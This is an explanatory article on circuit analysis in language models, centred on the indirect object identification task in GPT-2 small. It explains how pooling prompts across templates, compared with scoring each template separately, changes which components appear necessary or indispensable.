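# Pooled and template-level analysis of language model circuits, and how splitting a task changes which components look necessary

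## Circuits, prompt templates and what it means for a component to be necessary

Circuit analysis explains a language model's behaviour by finding the small part of the network that produces it. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that works back from a trained network's parameters to the procedure the network carries out. A researcher picks a narrow behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and writes hundreds or thousands of prompts that bring it out. They then look for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's parts that still produces the behaviour after the researcher switches off the rest.

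The prompts usually come from templates, which are sentence frames with slots for names, places and objects. Most researchers pool the prompts and run one search for one circuit. Template-level analysis instead runs the search, or at least the scoring, separately on each kind of prompt. The two approaches can give different results about which parts of the network are necessary for a task. A part that looks necessary on the pooled prompts may turn out to be unnecessary on each template by itself. Understanding this difference requires a fairly precise idea of what a circuit is, how researchers switch components off, and what "necessary" means.

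### The computation graph and ablation

A transformer, the standard type of language model, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer adds to without overwriting. The additions come from attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLP blocks, small feed-forward networks that transform the information already at a position.

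The stream is a running sum, so the input to any component is exactly the sum of the outputs of the components before it. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this literature, has 12 layers of 12 heads each. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. The number is so high because each head's query, key and value inputs are counted separately. The queries and keys determine which earlier positions the head reads from, and the values determine what it copies. A circuit is a subgraph that connects the model's input to its output.

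Switching a component off (ablating it) is less simple than it sounds, since something has to take the place of its output. There are three common substitutes. Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros. Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some reference set of prompts. Resample ablation, also known as activation patching, puts in the output that the component had on a different, "corrupted" prompt. For "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", the corrupted prompt would be "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". Hanna and colleagues apply this edge by edge, so that the input to a node v becomes

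input to v = Σ [ i · z(u) + (1 − i) · z′(u) ]

where the sum runs over all earlier nodes u, z(u) is the output of u in the current run, z′(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt, and i is 1 if the edge from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every i at 1 this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With every i at 0 it is the ordinary model on the corrupted one.

Zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) observed in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Later components may depend on the average output as a kind of constant, so setting the output to zero can break the model for reasons unrelated to the task. Replacing the output with its mean or a corrupted output avoids this problem. However, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both replacements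 remove only the information that varies across the prompts. The rest of the model still supplies whatever is constant, such as ordinary grammar or the expectation that a name comes next. A stand-alone circuit passes a harder test because it works with everything outside it set to zero. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call such a circuit a sheaf, a notion they credit to Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*.

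Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two ablated in quite the same way. Some replaced whole nodes, while others replaced paths or single edges, and some did so at every token position, while others did so only at chosen ones. When they varied such details on published circuits, the scores changed a great deal. They conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it. Any claim that a component is necessary therefore also depends partly on the ablation.

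### Indirect object identification

One task recurs throughout this literature. In indirect object identification, or IOI, which Wang and colleagues introduced, a sentence mentions two people, then mentions one of them again as the giver of something, and breaks off where the receiver's name should come. The names can stand in either of two orders:

- ABBA: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
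- BABA: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The answer is "Mary" in both. The letters show the order of the names, including the answer, where A is the receiver and B is the giver, who is named twice. The answer is therefore the first name in an ABBA prompt and the second in a BABA prompt. A model could get every ABBA prompt right by repeating the first name, without identifying the indirect object, but the same rule would fail on every BABA prompt.

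Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, each usable in both orders, for 30 frames in total. They filled the slots from lists of 100 English first names and 20 common words for places and objects, all one token long so that positions would line up. Some templates are nearly identical. Two describe a long argument after which one person speaks to the other, and differ only in whether a comma or a full stop divides the two halves. Others differ more from the standard frame, such as the one that begins "Friends [B] and [A] found a [OBJECT]" and the one that opens with the place. In every template, the repeated name is not the answer.

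A model can solve all of these prompts by finding the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining name. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that works roughly this way.

The circuit first detects the repeated name. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Induction heads reach the same result with the help of previous-token heads, which copy information about each token to the position of the next one. At the end of the prompt, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this information and pass it to the queries of the name-mover heads, which suppresses their attention to "John". The S-inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head. The name-mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, then attend to the remaining name and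 copy it to the output. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the correct name. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers hedge against confident mistakes.

Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. They replaced the heads' output with output from altered prompts in which one or both signals were scrambled or reversed, and measured the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. That preference was roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal counts as 1 when intact and −1 when reversed. Reversing the position signal alone was enough to make the model favour the wrong name. The circuit therefore relies mostly on where the repeated name first appeared, which is exactly what differs between ABBA and BABA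 prompts.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, performance fell by only 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little before, took over the copying. The 26 heads include eight of these backup name movers.

They knocked out components by mean ablation, taking the averages over "ABC" prompts, which keep the templates but use three unrelated names, so that no name repeats. In an earlier version of the work they had averaged over ordinary IOI prompts, and knocking out the heads that detect the repetition then had little effect, because the average still contained the information that some name was repeated. They also computed a separate average for each template, since the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. The search and the scores, however, pooled all fifteen templates.

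### Faithfulness and overlap

A logit is the raw score a model gives to a candidate token. The usual measure on IOI is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. A difference of zero means the model considers the two names equally likely. GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 over 100,000 IOI prompts, and ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

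Faithfulness is the share of this behaviour that a circuit keeps:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

Here m is the chosen measure, averaged over the prompts. m(full) is its value for the whole model, m(C) its value with everything outside the circuit C ablated, and m(empty) its value with every component ablated. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer this form because 0 always means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the model. Wang and colleagues instead reported the difference between the full model and their circuit, which was 0.46. The full model scored 3.56, so the circuit scored 3.10. If m(empty) is 0, meaning the fully ablated model favours neither name, the faithfulness is 3.10 / 3.56, or 0.87. If m(empty) is −1, meaning it favours the wrong name by 1, the same circuit's faithfulness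 is 4.10 / 4.56, or 0.90.

The score can also exceed 1 when the circuit outperforms the model, or fall below 0 when it does worse than an empty circuit, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) note in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. For example, a circuit can easily outperform the model by leaving out the negative name movers. Mueller and colleagues therefore distinguish two aims that tend to be conflated under the word "faithful": finding the parts that help, and matching the model with its harmful parts included. Because m is an average, a score of 0.87 may come from a circuit that does tolerably on every template or from one that does very well on most and badly on a few.

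Researchers compare two circuits by their overlap, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in at least one of them. This ratio is also called the Jaccard index or intersection over union. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each that share 500 have an overlap of 500 / 1,500, or 0.33. Overlap describes only structure. Hanna and colleagues found that high overlap with a known circuit does not guarantee high faithfulness, and they warn against using overlap as a substitute for measuring faithfulness.

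### Sufficient, necessary on removal, indispensable

People can mean different things when they call a component "necessary" for a task, and this causes much of the confusion over circuits. Here, a circuit is adequate for a set of prompts if it meets a chosen threshold on them, such as a faithfulness of 0.8.

A set of components is sufficient if it is adequate by itself, with everything else ablated. A faithfulness score tests whether a set is sufficient, but not whether some other set would have done as well.

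A component is necessary on removal if ablating it in the otherwise intact model brings performance below the threshold. This test is very common and takes little compute, but backup heads are its main weakness. By this test, the three name movers of the IOI circuit are not necessary even as a group, although they do most of the copying in the undamaged model. The result for a set can also differ sharply from the results for its individual members. When Chen and colleagues cut any one of three particular edges in GPT-2 small, IOI accuracy stayed at 99.8% or above, but it was 31.2% when they cut all three.

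A component is indispensable if every adequate circuit contains it, and a set of components is indispensable if every adequate circuit contains at least one of them. Indispensability is the strongest of the three claims, and readers tend to infer it when a paper refers to "the" circuit for a task. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, make a similar distinction between the units that a network needs in its current configuration and the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share.

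Neither kind of necessity reliably implies the other. Suppose that one head adds a harmful signal and a second head cancels it. Removing the second head from the full model lets the harmful signal through, so the head is necessary on removal. Yet a circuit that leaves out both heads may work well, in which case the second head is not indispensable. Whether an indispensable component must also be necessary on removal depends on whether "adequate" includes a limit on size. If it does not, the full model minus one component is a candidate circuit, so a component that the model can lose without harm cannot be indispensable. But researchers want small circuits, commonly a few per cent of the edges or less. Every adequate circuit that small might depend on a component that the full model can lose without harm, because the full model has other components that can take over.

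Wang and colleagues knew that faithfulness alone establishes little, and their example shows why. Suppose a model runs two identical, separate circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. Each circuit is sufficient, so no component of either is necessary on removal, and none is indispensable. But a pair made up of one vital component from each circuit is indispensable as a set, because every adequate circuit must include at least one of the two.

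They therefore added two tests. The first, completeness, checks whether the circuit and the full model still behave alike after the same components are knocked out of both. Their circuit passed when they chose the knockouts at random or by class of head, but failed when they searched for the worst case, where the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The second, minimality, checks whether each head matters once some set of other heads has been removed. Every head passed, with an effect of at least 1%. But passing doesn't show that a head is indispensable, because the researcher can disable the alternatives first. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads, about half the size, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. So about half of the heads in the published circuit are unnecessary if the only requirement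 is faithfulness on the pooled prompts.

Indispensability is also the hardest of the three to establish, because a graph with 32,491 edges has 2 to the power of 32,491 subgraphs, too many to check. Finding one adequate circuit that lacks a component refutes the claim that the component is indispensable. Failing to find such a circuit supports the claim but doesn't prove it, and the strength of that support depends on how good the search was.

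### How researchers find a circuit

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the routine that most earlier studies had followed by hand. The researcher chooses a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure; decides how finely to divide the model into nodes; and then patches one connection after another to strip out whatever the behaviour does not need. Automated methods take over the last step. In the common version that Rai and colleagues set out, the method gives every edge e a score s(e; x) on every prompt x, averages over the n prompts,

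s(e) = (1/n) · Σ s(e; x)

and ranks the edges by the result. The circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness, generally 80% or more, on prompts held back for testing.

Three families of methods supply most of the evidence on pooled and separated prompts.

ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and works back from the output towards the input, replacing each edge's signal with its value on the corrupted prompt. If this raises the average divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge.

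EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate the effect of each replacement, which avoids a separate run for every edge. It multiplies the change in an edge's signal by the average gradient of the loss over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs (five in their experiments). The averaging is needed because the gradient at the clean input alone can be close to zero even for an edge that matters.

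Circuits can also be found by training a mask. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) freezes the model's weights, gives every edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and uses gradient descent to push as many of these numbers to 0 as the task allows. Edges at 0 carry the corrupted signal. The masks of Yu and colleagues, as Chen and colleagues apply them, instead set removed edges to zero, which yields stand-alone circuits.

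The circuit found depends on the method used. Mueller and colleagues scored methods across many circuit sizes and found that attribution methods (the EAP-IG family) and learned masks located circuits best. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports much worse results for EAP-IG at the small sizes ACDC produces. On models with more than 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits of matching size recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. A method that scores well across many sizes can therefore do badly on small circuits, which is where claims about necessary components usually come from. Yu and colleagues argue that patching-based methods also tend to miss essential parts, so the model performs adequately even after the supposed circuit is removed.

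All of these methods pool the prompts, so none of them can return two circuits when the model uses one mechanism for half of the prompts and another for the rest. The ranking methods average their scores over the prompts before choosing any edges, ACDC decides each deletion from an average divergence, and a learned mask is fitted to the whole set of prompts. Rai and colleagues call the assumption that a single mechanism implements the task an unstated hypothesis, and they note that no step in the workflow could show it to be false.

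Chen and colleagues identify a related assumption, that each capability has one unique or nearly unique circuit. A model might violate this by having several interchangeable circuits for the same prompts. It might also handle ABBA and BABA prompts by different mechanisms, which would violate the separate assumption that it uses one mechanism across templates. Researchers who find different circuits on two templates have to work out which of these they have found.

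Conmy and colleagues advised choosing a clearly defined behaviour because its circuit would be easier to interpret than "a mix of circuits corresponding to a vague behavior". IOI has always been treated as clearly defined, but the researchers who found its circuit had doubts from the start about whether its fifteen templates and two name orders amount to one behaviour inside the model. In 2022 they wrote that the circuits for individual templates probably differed in subtle ways they did not understand. The logit difference had a standard deviation of about 40%, which would be about 1.4 on a mean of 3.56, and they had no good hypothesis to explain it. The variation could have come from sentence structure or from meaning, since a dog is a plausible recipient of a bone but not of a kiss. They could not tell these apart because they had averaged every experiment over the full mix of prompts,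 and they thought it likely that the circuit they had found was just the one most active across that mix.

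## The logic of necessity when prompts are pooled

Some differences between pooled and separate results follow from the definitions of "adequate" and "indispensable", whatever the model. The simple set argument below is derived from those definitions and does not come from the circuit literature. The small numerical examples use invented numbers.

### How pooling can make a component indispensable

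Let X be a set of prompts and F(X) the set of all circuits that are adequate on X. N(X) is the set of components that are indispensable for X, meaning those that appear in every circuit in F(X).

Now suppose that a pooled task P has two parts, A and B, and that a circuit counts as adequate on P only if it is adequate on each part. Then

F(P) = F(A) ∩ F(B)

Every circuit on the pooled list is also on the list for A. A component that appears in all the circuits for A must therefore appear in all the pooled circuits, and the same goes for B. So

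N(P) ⊇ N(A) ∪ N(B)

A component that is indispensable before pooling stays indispensable afterward. Pooling can also make other components indispensable, because the pooled list of circuits is shorter, and the circuits that drop off may be the ones that worked without a particular component.

Suppose a model can solve ABBA prompts with edge a or edge c, and BABA prompts with edge b or edge c. If a circuit may have only one edge, the adequate circuits are {a} and {c} for ABBA, and {b} and {c} for BABA. Only {c} is on both lists, so edge c is indispensable for the pooled task, although it is not indispensable for either name order alone. If a circuit may have two edges, {a, b} also solves the pooled task, so c is no longer indispensable. The pooled task requires "(a or c) and (b or c)", which is equivalent to "c, or both a and b". The three-edge IOI core of Chen and colleagues fits this pattern,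 since their search found good circuits without it for each name order but not for the two together.

If no circuit is adequate on the pooled prompts, F(P) is empty and every component is trivially indispensable. A claim of indispensability is therefore meaningful only if the researcher has found at least one adequate circuit for the same prompts under the same size limit.

### When the gap should disappear

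Pooling prompts adds no necessary components under two assumptions. The first is that a circuit that is adequate on some prompts stays adequate on them when edges are added. The second is that circuits can be of any size.

Take a component e that is indispensable for neither A nor B. Some circuit that is adequate on A must lack e, and so must some circuit that is adequate on B. Their union also lacks e. It contains the whole of the circuit for A, so by the first assumption it is adequate on A, and it is adequate on B for the same reason. By the second assumption it is not too big. It is therefore an adequate pooled circuit without e, which means e is not indispensable for the pooled task, and

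N(P) = N(A) ∪ N(B)

If a component looks indispensable for the pooled task but not for either part, then either the size limit ruled out the union of the two parts' circuits, the two circuits interfere with each other, or the search missed a pooled circuit that works without the component.

The size limit is the simplest explanation to check. Two circuits of 1,000 edges each can have a union of up to 2,000 edges, so limiting the pooled circuit to 1,000 as well sets a harder test for the pooled task. Allowing the pooled circuit 2,000 edges removes this explanation.

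Interference has an obvious way to arise in IOI. Suppose that edge a always adds 2 to the logit of the first name, edge b always adds 2 to the logit of the second name, and edge c adds 2 to the logit of the receiver, whichever position it is in. A circuit is adequate if the right name leads by at least 2. Edge a solves ABBA and edge b solves BABA, but together they produce a lead of 0 on every prompt. Adding a to c doesn't work either, because it raises the lead to 4 on ABBA and lowers it to 0 on BABA. The only adequate pooled circuits are {c} and {a, b, c}, so no circuit of any size can solve the pooled task without c.

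In this example, the pooled result is more informative. Edges a and b are position shortcuts, and each gives the right answer for its own name order without identifying the recipient. A component can therefore become avoidable after a split just because the split made the task easier.

A researcher can help tell the three explanations apart by combining the two part circuits and scoring their union on each part separately. If the union passes and is within the size limit, the pooled search missed it. If it passes but is too large, the size limit may explain the gap. If it fails, those two circuits interfere, although another pair might not.

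Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the term "monotonicity" for the assumption that extra edges never hurt. They prove that it holds under a demanding test. The circuit must match the model over a continuous range of inputs, while the components outside it take any values that the model could produce over an input range at least as wide, in any combination. Monotonicity holds because a component added to the circuit only takes values that the test already allowed.

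The usual ablations are much weaker tests because each fixes the components outside the circuit at a single set of values. Hadad and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on small image classifiers. Depending on the dataset, only 33–63% of the circuits they found with zero or mean ablation still matched the model when the outside values could vary over a continuous range. These percentages can't be applied to language models, which are far larger and which current verification tools cannot handle at full scale. But the comparison shows that a circuit can pass an ordinary ablation test without meeting the condition that would guarantee monotonicity.

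There is also direct evidence that extra components can hurt a circuit's performance in language models. Adding the negative name movers to an IOI circuit that lacks them could push it below the threshold. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes such heads as an unsolved problem for judging circuits.

### Sets of components

The same argument works for sets. A set S is indispensable for a task if every adequate circuit contains at least one member of S. If S is indispensable for one part, it is also indispensable for the pooled task, because any circuit adequate for the pooled task is adequate for that part. Conversely, if extra edges never hurt and size is unlimited, a set that is indispensable for the pooled task is indispensable for at least one part. Otherwise, one circuit would solve A and another would solve B, and their union would solve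 the pooled task without any member of S.

In the simple example without interference, {a, c} is indispensable for ABBA and {b, c} for BABA. With no size limit, both sets are indispensable for the pooled task, but none of the three edges is indispensable alone. A researcher who reports only single indispensable components would report nothing and miss most of the structure.

Hadad and colleagues call such sets blocking sets, and prove that under monotonicity the smallest adequate circuit is the smallest collection of components that includes at least one member of every blocking set. In the example, a circuit has to include a member of {a, c} and a member of {b, c}, and {c} is the smallest that does. For ABBA alone, a circuit only has to include a member of {a, c}, so {a} would also be adequate. Pooling adds blocking sets, so the smallest pooled circuit can be larger than the smallest circuit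 for either part but never smaller.

Monotonicity also means that, when circuit size is unlimited, a researcher can test whether a component is indispensable with a single ablation. If removing the component breaks the full model, any smaller circuit without it would fail too, because adding edges never hurts performance. Without monotonicity, a single ablation may not show that a component is indispensable, and a circuit may not be minimal even if each of its parts is needed.

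Hadad and colleagues use a toy network to show that a circuit can fail when any one of its parts is removed, even though none of those parts is indispensable. The network's output is the exclusive-or (XOR) of six components, where XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The whole network returns its second input, x2, and a circuit is adequate if it does the same for all input values. One component carries x2 and two others each carry x1. The circuit made of these three is adequate because the two copies of x1 cancel. Removing any one of the three breaks it, but removing both copies of x1 leaves the x2 component, which is adequate alone. The x2 component is also dispensable, because the network has another component that carries "x1 XOR x2", and combining that with one copy of x1 gives x2.

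### What averaging does to the argument

The reasoning above assumes that a pooled circuit must be adequate on every part. Most studies instead require an average to exceed a threshold, so the inclusion N(P) ⊇ N(A) ∪ N(B) can fail.

Suppose the threshold is 80% accuracy on an even mix of ABBA and BABA prompts. A circuit that scores 100% on ABBA and 60% on BABA passes, although it is inadequate on BABA alone. If this circuit lacks edge b, and no circuit without b can exceed 60% on BABA, then b is indispensable for BABA but not for the pooled task. With a strict requirement, pooling can only add to the set of indispensable components, but with an average it can also remove some.

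The effect grows with the number of templates and with the unevenness of the mix. With fifteen equally common templates, a circuit could be perfect on nine, choose between two names at random on the other six, and still average 80%, because a random choice is right half the time. If 80% of the prompts come from one template, a circuit that is always right on that template and always wrong on the rest also passes.

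Logit differences have no upper limit, so a circuit that exceeds the full model's score on one part of the task can also offset a low score on the other. For example, a faithfulness of 1.3 on ABBA and 0.3 on BABA averages to 0.8 if the full model has the same score on both parts and so does the empty circuit.

Even with averaging, a component can look necessary for the pooled prompts when no part needs it. In the one-edge example, suppose edge a scores 100% on ABBA and 50% on BABA, and edge b does the reverse. Each averages 75% and fails the threshold, so c still looks indispensable. The same threshold can also hide a component that one part does need. The set argument holds again if the lowest score on any part, rather than the average, must exceed the threshold.

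### Dilution and cancellation

Averaging also affects which edges a search selects in the first place, because attribution methods rank edges by their average score over the prompts.

Suppose edge a has an effect of 4.0 on ABBA prompts and none on BABA prompts, edge b has the opposite pattern, and edge c has an effect of 2.5 on both. The edge with the largest effect is a on ABBA prompts and b on BABA prompts. Over an even mix, a and b each average 2.0, so c ranks first. Pooling dilutes the effects of template-specific edges, and the dilution gets worse as the number of templates rises. An edge with an effect of 4.0 on only one of fifteen equally common templates averages about 0.27. Rai and colleagues make the same point when they warn that pooled attribution may only partly recover a mechanism that few prompts use.

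Effects cancel only when they have opposite signs. An edge that always favours the first name might add 3 to the logit difference on ABBA and subtract 3 on BABA. Its average effect is then 0, the same as for an edge with no effect. Position shortcuts behave this way, so a signed average over both name orders can hide them completely.

Researchers can limit cancellation by taking absolute values, but the order of the steps matters:

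| Effect on ABBA | Effect on BABA | Signed average | Absolute value after averaging | Absolute values before averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| +3.0 | −3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Taking the absolute value after averaging recovers edges that consistently hurt, but not edges that help on one part and hurt on the other. Taking absolute values before averaging recovers both kinds. Neither method corrects for dilution, and the edge with the largest effect on any part, 4.0, ranks last in the final column. Ranking edges by their largest average effect on any one part would put it first, but the researcher would have to know the parts in advance.

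Taking absolute values before averaging also has a drawback. An edge whose effect switches between +1 and −1 across prompts, for no systematic reason, gets a score of 1.0, the same as an edge that reliably contributes 1.0.

Published methods differ on this point. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), the predecessor of EAP-IG. EAP takes the absolute value of each edge's score on each pair of clean and corrupted prompts, averages these values across pairs and keeps the top-ranked edges. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines a component's contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but estimates it by averaging absolute values, because positive and negative estimates might otherwise cancel and make an important component look minor.

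Kramár and colleagues also measure how much cancellation occurs. For a component with effect I(x) on prompt pair x, their cancellation ratio is

1 − |Σ I(x)| / Σ |I(x)|

The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. The edge with effects of +3 and −3 has a ratio of 1, and the diluted edge with effects of 4 and 0 has a ratio of 0. The paper reports frequent cancellation on IOI in models of several sizes. Its IOI prompts came from one template, with six names that gave 120 prompt pairs, so separating prompts by template would not have removed the cancellation. The paper does not measure how many important components a signed average would have missed as a result.

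Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured a closely related effect within single prompts. An edge can have a positive effect at one token position and a negative effect at another, and most automated methods add these together. On IOI in GPT-2 small, they ranked the edges by EAP score in two ways, taking absolute values either before or after summing over positions. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings. As a control, they applied the same method to different subsets of the prompts, and the difference was 3.9%. Among the top 10% of edges, the two rankings differed by 12.1%, compared with 2.3% in the control.

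They also found the counterpart of dilution, in which edges with small effects at many positions can outrank an edge with a large effect at only one. The top 1% of edges by summed effect across positions differed by 17.5% from the top 1% by largest effect at any position, compared with 3.6% in the control.

Cancellation was milder in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which computed a separate EAP-IG score for each edge at each position in five models. Adding the signed scores across positions cancelled 7–13% of the total absolute score. These percentages measure lost score rather than changes in ranking, so they are not directly comparable with the 17.1%. In these models, 64–74% of the total was at the position where the model makes its prediction, which left relatively little at other positions to cancel it. The harm done by signed averages therefore varies with the task and has to be measured.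 Both studies concern positions within a prompt, so they support the arithmetic of dilution and cancellation but don't show how large either effect is across templates.

### AND, OR and additive combinations

Pooling worsens another limitation of ablation. Researchers usually remove components one at a time, and the effect they measure depends on how the components combine.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. In an AND combination, C needs both A and B to work, while in an OR combination it needs only one. Researchers can test the components by noising, another name for resample ablation, to see whether the behaviour breaks. They can also do the reverse, called denoising, by inserting the clean value into a run on the corrupted prompt to see whether the behaviour returns.

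Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the additive combination, in which each input contributes its own share. For two inputs, the expected results are:

| Combination | Noise one input | Noise both inputs | Denoise one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Behaviour breaks | Behaviour breaks | No recovery |
| OR | No change | Behaviour breaks | Full recovery |
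| Additive | Partial loss | Full loss | Partial recovery |

Noising one component at a time therefore misses OR combinations, because the other input is still there. Testing pairs would reveal those with two inputs, but the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs, and an OR combination with three inputs would require testing triples.

In the simple example, the model solves ABBA with "a or c" and BABA with "b or c". Removing any single edge from the full model changes nothing on either name order. Removing a and c together breaks ABBA but not BABA, so pooled accuracy falls only to 75% if the model then guesses on ABBA. A researcher who saw only the pooled score might conclude that a and c each contribute partially to the task. Separate scores of 50% on ABBA and 100% on BABA would show that the removal affected only ABBA.

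A method such as ACDC, which deletes edges one after another, does better than removing each edge in isolation, but its result can depend on the order. In this example, if it tests a first, it deletes a and then b, and must keep c. If it tests c first, it deletes c and must keep both a and b. The two runs use the same model and prompts but return circuits that share no edges. Separate searches on two templates can therefore return different circuits even when the model treats the templates alike.

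Chen, Zhu and colleagues looked for the three types in GPT-2 small by building one circuit with noising and another of about the same size with denoising. They classified edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as additive. The circuits need to be similar in size because additive edges end up in the wrong class if one circuit is much larger.

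They then removed one or two edges of the same type from the same receiving component and measured how far the model's IOI predictions moved. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two additive edges did clearly more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect, but this follows almost automatically from the classification, since OR edges are by definition those that noising did not pick out. The AND result is better evidence because the classification does not guarantee it.

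A comparison of the edges with the known IOI circuit showed that OR combinations almost always joined heads with the same function, while AND combinations typically joined heads with different functions. This suggests that many of the alternatives are interchangeable copies of one step rather than different ways of doing the task, so two circuits with little overlap can still use the same mechanism.

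They also derive what the smallest circuits should contain. A faithful circuit needs every AND edge and every additive edge, but only one edge from each OR combination. A set whose removal breaks the task needs every OR edge and every additive edge, but only one edge from each AND combination. Most searches are designed to find small, faithful circuits, which favors dropping the alternative edges in an OR combination. The remaining edge is not indispensable, and in ACDC and learned masks, which edge remains can depend on the search order or the starting values. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this by comparing 30 circuits per method from different random seeds. Adding denoising to the search made the circuits more alike. The average number of edges on which two circuits differed fell by about 90 for learned masks with 1,000 edges on IOI, and by about 22 for ACDC.

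Real components rarely fit these types exactly. Heimersheim and Nanda treat backup heads as OR combinations, but cite evidence that backups restore only about 70% of the lost effect. Removing a head that contributes 3.0 to the logit difference would then lower it by 0.9, and whether researchers call the head necessary would depend on their threshold. XOR combinations, as in the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, fit none of the three types.

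The choice of measure can also make one type look like another. Suppose three edges each add 1 to the logit difference, and everything else in the model subtracts 1.5. The right name leads by 1.5 with all three edges and by 0.5 with two, but trails by 0.5 with one. Accuracy is perfect after one removal and zero after two, even though the contributions are purely additive. Accuracy follows a similar pattern in the three-edge core of Chen and colleagues, where cutting any one edge has almost no effect but cutting any two lowers accuracy to about 31%. A researcher cannot tell from accuracy alone whether such edges back each other up or add together. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures such as the logit difference for this reason.

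### Counting every circuit in a small network

Nobody can list F(X), the collection of all adequate circuits, for a large model. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks small enough to check exhaustively, to find out whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, meaning that the usual criteria single out one explanation for a given behaviour.

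Their main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 gave the right answer on all the validation data. They then looked for ways to interpret each of these 85 as a series of logic gates consistent with its neurons' activity, and found 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

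They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. To test a match, they changed an intermediate step in the algorithm and the corresponding activity in the network, and checked that both gave the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm, so even intervening on the network's internal activity did not settle which algorithm it was using.

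As hidden layer width increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no valid explanation. The circuit counts are underestimates because, to save time, the researchers considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match.

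They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, but could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid ones. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid account.

F(X) can be very large even for a single, undivided task, so a researcher who finds one circuit on ABBA and another on BABA may have found two members of the same collection. But the count of 85 alone does not show whether any neuron is indispensable, because all 85 circuits could share one.

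Méloux and colleagues also trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, with one output for each. The number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, with no significant change after that. They had expected that a network computing more gates would use its neurons more economically. The drop resembles the effect of pooling, where more requirements leave fewer adequate circuits, but it has a different cause, because the training changed the model itself, whereas pooling changes the prompts used to test a fixed model.

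These were tiny networks without attention that learned very simple tasks. Chen and colleagues note that circuits in this sense also differ from those in a transformer's residual stream. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why.

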